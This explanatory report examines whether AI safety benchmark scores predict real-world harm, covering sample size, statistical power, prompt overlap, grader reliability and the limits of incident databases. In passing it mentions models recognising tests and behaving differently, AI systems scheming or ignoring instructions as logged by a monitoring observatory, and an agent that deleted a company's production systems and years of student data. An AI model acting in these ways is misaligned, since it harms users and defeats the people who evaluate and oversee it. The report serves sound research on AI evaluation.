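# Pooling Small Evaluations to Test Whether AI Safety Benchmarks Predict Real Incidents

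## The question, and why no single dataset can answer it

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure how often an AI model behaves harmfully. For example, a benchmark might give a chatbot a few hundred requests for help with fraud, harassment or weapons and record the share it answers. Developers cite the scores when they release a model, and outside auditors use them when advising on deployment. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how regulators have also begun to use them in risk assessment, for instance under the European Union's AI Act. All three groups treat the score as a forecast. The question is whether they should expect a model that scores worse than another on a safety benchmark to cause more harm once both are in use.

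There are reasons to doubt that benchmark scores predict real incidents. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the actual harm. One reason is that a raw refusal rate weights every kind of request equally, while users make some kinds far more often than others. For example, Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, failed to refuse 2.2% of prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of prompts about hate on one benchmark, roughly a twofold difference. Yu and colleagues multiplied these rates by how often each subject comes up in a large collection of real chatbot conversations. They estimated that the model would fail to refuse a self-harm request in about 1 of every 100,000 queries, and a hate request in about 7. A model that fails mostly on rare requests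 could therefore score worse than another model but do less harm.

On the other hand, if a model's safeguards fail easily in a test, they may fail easily everywhere. The score would then predict harm well even if no user ever typed anything like the test prompts. Only data on harm after release can show which of these happens in practice.

### Predictor, criterion and predictive validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI, with hiring tests. They call the test score the predictor and the later outcome it should forecast, such as job performance, the criterion. Predictive validity is the strength of the association between a score and a criterion measured later. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how to assess it by giving the test, obtaining an independent measure of the criterion for the same people, and computing a correlation.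 If both measurements happen at about the same time, the result is concurrent validity, which is less useful for forecasting.

With AI, the subjects are models instead of job applicants, and the predictor is a benchmark score from before release. The criterion is some measure of harm after release, such as the number of incidents (recorded events in which a deployed AI system caused or nearly caused harm) relative to how much people used the model. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, gives essentially the same definition, which is whether the score predicts performance in real deployment.

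Whether a benchmark measures the quality in its name is a separate question from whether it predicts incidents. Psychologists call the first question construct validity, and much of the recent criticism of AI benchmarks concerns it. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), for example, audits HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, to examine whether a single tendency to decline such requests lies behind models' answers. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the difference with an employer who gives workers a test with blocks. The employer doesn't care whether anyone can manipulate blocks, only whether the score predicts something that matters on the job. Similarly, a benchmark with a muddled idea of "safety" might predict incidents rather well, while a clean measure of refusal might predict nothing if most harm came through requests that no model refuses.

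Predictive validity needs a criterion worth predicting. Conclusions based on a faulty criterion can mislead the people who act on them, according to SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), guidance from a professional body for workplace psychologists. Some AI risks have no accepted criterion. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of properties such as situational awareness (roughly, a model's grasp of its own circumstances), leaves out predictive validity for that reason. Harms such as fraud or dangerous medical advice are easier to measure in principle, because they are events that somebody could count.

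### The evaluation gap

The best-known statement of the problem is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before deployment "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". In one study it cites, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable versions. In another, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting. The report adds that models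 now more often distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over.

These studies show that a benchmark can miss harm, but they do not measure how strong the link is across models. "Not reliably" could mean a correlation of zero or one large enough to be useful. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) has the same limit. It collects 28 deployment cases, in fields such as education, healthcare and law, where strong benchmark results did not lead to real-world usefulness. The paper is right that researchers rarely check benchmarks against the outcomes they are supposed to represent, but a collection of failures cannot show how often benchmarks succeed. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues for judging agent evaluations by their predictive validity, and acknowledges that no data yet link its own rankings to deployed outcomes such as fewer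 incidents.

### What ten models can show

Suppose a researcher does obtain a benchmark score and a later harm rate for each of ten models. The usual summary is a correlation, written r, which runs from −1 to 1. To compute it, the researcher measures how far each model's score is above or below the average, in standard deviations (a measure of typical spread), and does the same for the harm rates. The researcher then multiplies each model's two distances together and averages the products. If models with higher (worse) scores tend to have higher harm rates, most of the products are positive and so is r. An r of 1 means the models lie exactly on a rising straight line, and an r of 0 means there is no straight-line relationship.

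*A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992) proposed calling a correlation of 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. A result of 0.3 would help modestly in choosing between model A and model B. If scores and harm rates jointly follow a bell curve, the worse-scoring of two randomly picked models is the more harmful one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The ten models are only a sample. Anyone who relies on the forecast wants it to hold for other models, including unreleased ones, and a different ten would have given a different r. Sampling error is the difference between the estimate and the true value that comes from seeing only a sample, and the standard error is its typical size. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated from the standard error. If researchers repeated the study many times with fresh models and calculated an interval each time, about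 95% of those intervals would contain the true correlation.

A correlation cannot go beyond 1, which makes its sampling error lopsided, so statisticians compute its confidence interval on a different scale, called Fisher's z. Lane's *Correlation* explains how to convert r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], compute the interval for z, and convert its two ends back to r. The standard error of z is √(1/(n − 3)), where n is the number of models. *The CORR Procedure*, in the manual for the SAS statistics package, gives the same formula.

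With r = 0.3 and ten models, z is 0.310 and its standard error is √(1/7), or 0.378. The 95% interval for z is 0.310 ± 1.96 × 0.378, or −0.431 to 1.050, which converts back to correlations from −0.41 to 0.78. This range includes both a benchmark on which worse scorers tend to be less harmful and one that predicts harm very well. In a given pair of models, the worse scorer could be the more harmful one anywhere from about 37% to about 79% of the time.

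The number of models a study needs depends on power, the chance that the study detects a correlation that really exists. A correlation is detected when the result passes a significance test that would give a false alarm 5% of the time if the true correlation were zero. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power. According to Cohen's tables, that requires 85 cases if the true correlation is 0.3, 28 if it is 0.5, and 783 if it is 0.1. A study is underpowered if it is too small to reliably detect an effect of the size that matters. The figures below come from Fisher's formula.

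| Models | 95% interval if the observed correlation is 0.3 | Power if the true correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.41 to 0.78 | about 13% |
| 20 | −0.16 to 0.66 | about 25% |
| 40 | −0.01 to 0.56 | about 47% |
| 85 | 0.09 to 0.48 | about 80% |

Low power also distorts significant results. With ten models, r has to reach about 0.63 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.3, every ten-model study that reports a significant positive link overstates it at least twofold. Null results are unreliable too. Cohen describes a survey of a psychology journal's 1984 volume, in which some researchers had taken a non-significant result as confirmation that no effect existed, even though the median power of their tests to detect a medium effect was 25%.

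A correlation between safety benchmarks can disappear when more models are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the same models through several tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. They used rank correlations, which compare the models' order on each test and ignore their raw scores. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless behaviour in records of agents' work and safety when faced with harmful tasks, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. Even with the larger panel, in a comparison with success on ordinary tasks, the smallest correlation they had an 80% chance of detecting was about 0.62. These results compare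 tests with other tests and include no measure of harm in real use.

### Why the samples stay small

Eighty-five suitable models are hard to find. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues note that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and elsewhere. Researchers who need only test scores can include small models and modified copies, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell still had just 13 models, nine of them modified versions of other models, and Wang and colleagues had at most 22 in their main panel. A study of harm has fewer models to choose from, because it needs ones with enough users for harm to show up.

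The scores that exist may not be comparable either. A developer can change the prompts, the scorer or the pass mark between releases. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that small differences in prompting and implementation can shift results, and that thin public reporting makes it harder to compare models or track them over time. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested the effect of scoring alone by applying the scorers from five benchmarks to the same model answers to each benchmark's prompts. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the average share of answers rated unsafe was 97% with that benchmark's own scorer and about 12% with JailbreakBench's. Across all combinations, changing the scorer moved unsafe rates more than changing the prompts did, although they call that comparison suggestive because the sample was small. A drop in a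 published score between releases may therefore reflect a new scorer, and a researcher who cannot rule that out has to discard the comparison or rerun the test.

Data on harm are scarcer than benchmark scores. A serious harm may occur in only a tiny fraction of conversations. Many harms emerge only after other companies have built a model into their own products, and the main public incident databases rely on voluntary reports. Developers disclose little of the usage data needed to turn incident counts into rates. For many models the recorded count of a given harm will be zero or close to it, and a zero can mean that the model is safe, that few people use it, or that nobody reported the harm. Ziosi and colleagues list the link between evaluation results and real-world impact among the field's open problems and see no consensus on how to improve it.

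### Pooling

Researchers can get around the shortage by pooling several small studies, each with its own benchmark, models and measure of harm, and estimating the link from all of them together instead of waiting for one study of 85 models. If twelve independent studies of ten models each shared one true correlation, the combined estimate would be about as precise as that of a single 85-model study, because the n − 3 in Fisher's formula totals 84 across the twelve studies and 82 for the single study. Pooling assumes that the studies estimate related quantities. Suppose one study compares resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards) with later reports of fraud, and another compares a test for flattery with complaints from users. Combining them helps only if knowing one correlation would improve a guess about the other. The two main methods, validity generalization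 and hierarchical Bayesian meta-analysis, both start from this assumption and use the spread of results among the studies to judge how closely related the quantities are.

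## How much one safety evaluation can tell

Pooling combines benchmark scores from many studies, and each score is an estimate. A benchmark's prompts are only a sample of the requests it could have included, and a model may answer the same prompt differently on a second try. The resulting random errors weaken the correlation between scores and later harm, so a researcher has to know how large they are before correcting for them.

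### Failure rates and clean results

A model that gives harmful answers to 26 of 520 prompts has a failure rate of 5%. If each prompt is an independent trial with the same chance p of failure, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. The standard error of the failure rate is then √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of prompts. Here it is 0.96 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 3.1% to 6.9%.

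Differences between models are harder to establish. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a model that fails on 1% of prompts with one that fails on 0.5%. A test with 520 prompts per model, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has about a 23% chance of detecting that difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

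If a model never fails, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true failure rate were certainly zero. A better approach is to find the highest true rate that would still leave a reasonable chance of seeing no failures. If the true rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. For 520 prompts, this probability falls to 5% when p is 0.57% (about 1 in 174), which is therefore the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n.

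A perfect score on 520 prompts rules out a failure rate of 1 in 100 fairly well, since a model with that rate would get a perfect score only 0.5% of the time. It doesn't rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, because a model with that rate would get a perfect score 59.4% of the time. If users sent that model a million similar requests, it would give about 1,000 harmful answers.

### The evidential ceiling

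Kaur then calculates how much a clean result should shift belief between two hypotheses. Under "elevated risk" the model fails at rate p_u, and under "acceptable risk" it fails at a lower rate p_s. Kaur mostly sets p_s to half of p_u because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under elevated risk divided by its probability under acceptable risk. For zero failures in n prompts it is

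Λ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

Multiplying the earlier odds of elevated risk by Λ gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong reassurance. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which a single result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. No result on a fixed set of prompts is more reassuring than zero failures, so Λ for a clean result on the largest test the budget allows measures the most reassurance such a test can provide.

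With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1 in 100, Λ is 0.073. Someone who began with even odds would now put the chance of elevated risk at about 7%. In Kaur's units, this is 3.78 bits of evidence, where each bit halves the odds. With an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000, Λ is 0.77, or 0.375 bits, and the same person would lower the chance only to about 44%. The evidence at this rate would be weak even if "acceptable" meant a model that never fails, instead of one that fails at half the elevated rate. Λ would then be 0.59, and the chance of elevated risk would still be about 37%.

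To find how many prompts a given amount of reassurance takes, Kaur sets a target τ for the likelihood ratio and solves for n:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)], or roughly −ln τ / (p_u(1 − r)),

where r is p_s divided by p_u. The number of prompts rises in proportion as the harm gets rarer.

| Effect of a clean result on the odds of elevated risk | Elevated rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
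|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them (τ = 0.5) | 138 prompts | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cuts them tenfold (τ = 0.1) | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts them a hundredfold (τ = 0.01) | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right target depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds that a model is safe, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, needs the target in the bottom row.

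By the same formula, if evaluators can run at most N prompts, a clean result cannot reach the target when the elevated rate is below about −ln τ / (N(1 − r)). For 100,000 prompts and a target of only halving the odds, this limit is about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, lies below the limit, because nobody has good measurements of those rates. If one does, no feasible benchmark can reach the target, and the case for safety has to rest on other evidence.

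One failure in 520 prompts can be stronger or weaker evidence than no failures, depending on the elevated rate being tested for. If that rate is 1 in 1,000, one failure multiplies the odds that the model has it by 1.54, a larger shift than no failures, which multiplies them by 0.77. If the rate is 1 in 100, one failure lowers the odds, because a model with that rate would fail about five times on average.

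The boundary also assumes a fixed scoring rule and a passive test, in which evaluators send prepared prompts and count failures. Skilled attackers may do better. Kaur gives a hypothetical example in which a full attack campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would then carry 3.17 bits of evidence, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns would carry less evidence than one did in the first case. Evaluators can estimate the success rate against dangerous models by attacking a model known to have the dangerous ability, though few laboratories report doing this. The estimate may be too high for a model that recognises tests.

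All of these figures depend on the trials being approximately independent, and they concern failures on requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is partly because the prompts are meant to imitate attackers, not ordinary users, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. A clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate after release unless there is some reason to think that failures in the test track failures in use.

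### Why similar prompts count for less

Benchmarks often include many prompts that share a template or reword the same request. If a model refuses one request for bomb-making instructions, it will probably refuse four rewordings of it too, so those four add little information.

*Intent Laundering* (2026) compared AdvBench's 520 prompts with one another and found that more than 45% were near-identical at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The count depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* (2025) removed duplicates by matching the text of the prompts and kept 491 of the 520.

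What matters statistically is whether the model's results on related prompts go together. Survey researchers have a standard correction for the same problem, which arises when they interview several people from one neighbourhood. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to work by Kish in 1965. For groups of equal size, the design effect is

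1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation in results that lies between groups. If ρ is 0, related prompts are no more alike in their results than unrelated ones. If ρ is 1, every prompt in a group gives the same result. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, and multiplying the standard error by its square root gives the corrected standard error.

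Suppose the 520 prompts form 52 groups of ten, with ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the prompts provide as much information as about 274 independent ones. The interval around the 5% failure rate widens from 3.1–6.9% to about 2.4–7.6%. When there are no failures, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from group to group, rather than using 274 as the sample size in the exact formula. In this example, the beta-binomial model raises the upper limit from 0.57% to about 0.8%.

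Measured design effects vary a great deal. *FUSE* (2026), a test of dangerous capabilities, has 200 harm queries, of which 162 are effectively unique, and calculates that ignoring the overlap makes intervals too narrow by a factor of only 1.11. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about industrial maintenance, is far more repetitive, with around 45 questions for each underlying rule. Its intraclass correlation was about 0.90 and its design effect about 40, so roughly 5,000 questions carried as much information as 130 independent ones. A safety benchmark may not be that repetitive, but the number of prompts alone doesn't show how much they overlap.

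Repeated answers to one prompt form a group as well. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reports harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that produce a harmful response (interval 0.33% to 3.09%) but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

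### Reliability

The standard error describes the noise in one model's score. Its effect on predictions of harm across models depends on how much the models really differ. Reliability expresses this as the variance of the true scores divided by the sum of the true-score and error variances. If the true failure rates of a group of models have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and the typical error is 1 point, reliability is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If the standard deviation were only 1 point, the same error would give a reliability of 0.5.

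To estimate reliability, researchers score the same models twice while changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed, the grader or the wording of the prompts. If the errors in the two sets of scores are independent and equally large, the correlation between the sets equals the reliability. Generalizability theory extends this to several sources of error by estimating how much each contributes to the total variance. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language models that mark the work of language learners, points out that repeated runs with one prompt and one grader only show how stable the result is for that prompt and grader. Generalising to other wordings or graders requires varying those too.

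Larsen varied the runs and the graders on refusal tests, giving 876 harmful prompts to four small open models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (a setting that controls randomness). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one of the labels "refuse", "partial" and "comply" across these combinations. For one of the models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority label on 92.5% of prompts. The figure was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. All four models had 12 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may be more consistent.

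Larsen also had two language models grade the responses of two of these models. The graders agreed on 89.1% of labels, but because most responses were plain refusals, graders who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62, below the 0.70 that *Measurement Without Validity* proposes for safety scoring on a closely related statistic. One grader labelled 5.6% of the responses as full compliance and the other 8.3%, so switching from the first grader to the second raised the measured failure rate by about half.

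Random changes in individual labels largely cancel out in a total. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of a general chatbot benchmark, rerunning the same grader on the same responses changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts but moved the total by only about a point. Asking the grader for a label alone lowered the total by about 4 points. Repeating the grading doesn't remove a consistent bias like this. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found the same in essay marking, where each model marked fairly consistently but made its own kind of error, so repetition "sharpens a biased estimate". *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applied the design effect to repeated ratings and found that ten ratings of an item by one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

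How much a grader's bias matters depends on how the scores are used. If one grader is equally harsh on every model, the models keep their order and the correlation with later harm hardly changes. The harshness does matter when a regulator sets a maximum failure rate, or when a researcher combines scores from different graders, as pooled studies often will.

### Which failures a score counts

A reliable score can still leave out much of what causes incidents. In a January 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues found that 81% (170) cover only predefined risks, for example with fixed lists of known jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new versions of known risks, and only two look for unforeseen risks. They also found that 79% (166) score safety only as pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Two models with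 the same failure rate could therefore differ widely in how harmful their failures are.

Yu and colleagues also weighted failure rates by prevalence, or how often users raise a subject, for two subjects more common than self-harm and hate. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 19.4% of prompts about sexual content and 15.2% of those about violence and extremism. The prevalence figures came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, where sexual content made up 5.93% of queries and violence and extremism made up 0.79%. Multiplying the two rates for each subject gives about 1,150 expected failures per 100,000 queries for sexual content and 120 for violence and extremism, nearly a tenfold difference.

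This weighting does not change how models rank within one subject, but it can reverse their ranking when several subjects are combined. On a simple average of Yu and colleagues' figures for four subjects (self-harm, hate, sexual content, and violence and extremism), Claude 3 Opus failed to refuse 14.9% of prompts, compared with 17.1% for Meta's Llama 3 8B, so Opus looks slightly safer. After weighting, Opus would fail on about 2.0% of all queries and Llama on about 1.4%, because Opus refused fewer requests about sexual content, by far the most common of the four subjects. A researcher who correlates scores with incidents could get different answers from the two averages.

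The weighted figures are rough. WildChat's users are not typical, and the method assumes that a model fails as often on real requests about a subject as on the benchmark's prompts, which may be much more extreme. The method also ignores severity. Yu and colleagues present it as an illustration of scale, and it does show that prevalence can matter more than the differences in refusal rates measured on benchmarks.

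### Whether tests with the same label agree

Researchers pooling studies might treat two benchmarks as interchangeable because both claim to measure refusal. Desai, Truong and colleagues tested this kind of assumption with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each claims to measure, such as refusal, bias or reasoning. After dropping eight benchmarks whose rankings were uninformative or unreliable, they calculated the rank correlation between every remaining pair.

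Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly ranked the models similarly, but safety benchmarks often didn't. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety. The gap was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so it isn't due to older, weaker models.

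Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as grader predicted their agreement much better than whether they were labeled as measuring the same thing. Some benchmarks also tracked something other than what their names suggested. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet BBQ was the only bias benchmark OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and the only one Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

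Refusing a plain request for malware and resisting an elaborate jailbreak may be different abilities, so safety benchmarks could disagree without being badly made. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that they are. Noise probably explains part of the disagreement, particularly where models' safety scores are close together, but capability benchmarks run on the same models agreed much better. When pooling results, one refusal benchmark's correlation with later harm therefore can't stand in for another's. An analysis that combines benchmarks has to let the true correlation differ between them, as hierarchical models do.

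## What incident databases record and what they miss

Testing whether benchmark scores predict harm also requires a record of harmful incidents that identifies the model behind each one. Harmful events must be about equally likely to be recorded whichever model caused them, or the comparison between models will be unfair.

There are five main public candidates for incident data. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. AIAAIC, which Charlie Pownall founded in 2019, covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which looks for AI systems that deceive users or ignore their instructions. The website *AI Hacking Incidents*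 tracks cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI.

| Collection | What one entry represents | How entries arrive | Does an entry identify the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A harm or near harm, with the reports about it | The public and experts submit reports, and editors search for more | Sometimes |
| OECD monitor | A group of news articles about one event | Software scans the news | Sometimes in the text, but users can't filter by model |
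| AIAAIC | An incident or controversy | Contributors and editors work from public reports | Sometimes |
| Loss of Control Observatory | An event that someone posted about on X | Software searches the posts and a language model scores them | Often the product, rarely the version |
| *AI Hacking Incidents* | One attack or campaign | The site draws on reports by companies, governments and the press | In 119 of 289 entries |

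### News reports and public submissions

Each incident in the AI Incident Database has a number and a page that gathers news stories, court filings and other reports about it. The numbering passed 1,800 in the autumn of 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* lists 101 new incidents for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 148 for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026). Over the twelve months from August 2025 to July 2026, the numbering rose by 466.

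These totals count incidents by the date editors added them, which can be years after the events. One incident in the 2026 batch, a deepfake investment scam in Britain, dates from 2020. Atherton, who edits the database, also warns that clusters of incidents partly reflect what the editors chose to research. Reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo led Atherton to search the local press and work backward, and at least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo as a result. The increase from 101 to 148 is therefore weak evidence that harm is growing.

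Much of the batch also has little to do with chatbot benchmarks. Atherton groups 27 incidents under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence and 18 under robotaxis, robots and other physical systems. Only 11 fall under chatbots and risks such as self-harm or violence, the category closest to what a refusal benchmark tests.

The OECD monitor is much more automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor then picks out incidents, as well as hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD's broad definition of an incident, quoted on the blog beSpacific, includes injury, damage to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of human rights or intellectual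 property law.

The number of entries in a database doesn't measure how many people were harmed or how many times a system failed, because entries can represent very different amounts of harm. In August 2026, newspapers reported that the Loss of Control Observatory had recorded over 300 incidents in a month. That story became a single entry in the monitor, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Similarly, the AI Incident Database has one entry for a moderation error in which Discord, a messaging platform, reportedly banned more than 8,000 users.

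Trends in the OECD's figures are hard to interpret too. The OECD describes a separate method for entries from before November 2024, so yearly totals from before and after that date may not be comparable. In a talk on the conference platform Underline, OECD researchers reported that the number of incidents was rising but remained a stable share of all AI-related events in the news. The monitor's home page describes a fall in incidents' share of AI news. Neither trend shows whether AI use is becoming safer, because news coverage of AI may grow faster or slower than use.

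In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched three of these collections for incidents affecting minors. Their final sample has 1,143 incidents from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The AIAAIC records dated incidents only by year. A developer may release several models in a year, so the year alone may not show which model was in use or whether the incident came before or after a benchmark test.

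### Posts on X

The Loss of Control Observatory draws on social media instead of the news. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its prototype, which searches X for evidence of scheming, meaning that an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers don't want. The search also covers related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction. Users often post screenshots of conversations in which an AI system did something alarming, or links to them, and the prototype uses these transcripts as its data.

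Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained an image or a chat link, and used words suggesting either scheming or a shocked reaction. They found 3,391,950. A fast, cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, then scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. Of these, 895 scored 5 or higher. The researchers merged posts about the same event and excluded experiments, which left 698 incidents.

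The incident count depends heavily on the threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the score for clear evidence with some weakness, such as a partial transcript or doubts about credibility. A threshold of 6 would have left 182. To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Weighted Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that gives little weight to small disagreements, was 0.70 between the experts and 0.77 between Claude and the experts' consensus. But a one-point difference is enough to change whether most of these incidents are counted.

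The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so more people complaining about AI doesn't fully explain the increase. New models may have misbehaved more often, people may have used AI agents more, or users may have become better at documenting what went wrong. Shaffer Shane and colleagues can't separate these explanations because they don't know how many interactions took place.

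Later figures suggest that the increase was not steady. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the number in June. The Chinese news site Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives the exact counts as 158 for June and 306 for July, with a total of 1,664 for 2026 so far. July's count works out at 9.9 incidents a day, about the same as the 10.0 a day in the last month of the original study. If the method stayed the same, the daily rate roughly halved by June and then rose back to its earlier level. The jump from June to July therefore looks like a sudden deterioration only if the March figures are left out.

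Most of the incidents caused little harm. In one of the more serious cases in the original study, an agent deleted a company's production systems, along with 2.5 years of student submissions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that misunderstood instructions might explain cases like this better than scheming. Researchers studying harm can count the deletion whatever its cause, but those testing a benchmark of deception need to know the cause, and they often can't determine it from a screenshot.

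### Whether an entry names the model

*AI Hacking Incidents* listed 289 attacks by 17 November 2026. There were 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026. Its compilers consider AI use confirmed in 146 cases, for example because a developer found it in its own logs. In another 110, a credible security firm or agency inferred it from traces such as code that looks machine-written. AI use is only suspected in the remaining 33.

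Of the 289 entries, 119 name a model. A researcher would have to drop the other 170, or 59%, before comparing incidents with benchmark scores. Evidence that an attacker used AI often doesn't identify the model, since code can look machine-written without showing which model wrote it.

The names are probably not missing at random. A developer can search its logs for an attacker's account and publish what it finds, so developers that investigate misuse carefully will tend to have more recorded attacks linked to their models. When attackers run a downloaded model on their own computers, the developer has no such logs. An analysis of the 119 named cases could therefore make a closely monitored model look more dangerous than one that nobody monitors.

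A name may also be too vague to identify the model. Many of the Observatory's published examples name only a product, such as Gemini or Claude. Each of these names covers several models, which may have quite different benchmark scores. Even a precise date doesn't always identify the model, because a developer may offer more than one version at a time.

### How an event reaches a database

A harmful event must meet four conditions to become a usable database entry. Someone must recognise that an AI system was involved and identify which one (attribution). Someone who knows about the event must make it public (disclosure). The database's software or editors must find the report (capture), and the event must fit the database's rules (scope). The reporting probability is the chance that an event meets all four conditions.

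For example, suppose people correctly attribute half of the harmful events involving model A. They disclose 10% of those, a database captures 20% of the disclosed events, and 80% of the captured events are within its scope. The reporting probability is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.8%. If model A causes 1,000 harmful events, the database will have about 8 entries for it. Now suppose model B causes only 500 but is more famous, so people disclose 30% instead of 10%. If the other rates are the same, the database will have about 12 entries for model B. Model B would look worse than model A despite causing half as many harmful events, even before adjusting for how much people use each model.

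If incidents were equally likely to be reported for every model, low reporting would make the counts smaller and noisier without favouring any model. But each step can make reporting more likely for some models than for others, which would bias comparisons between them.

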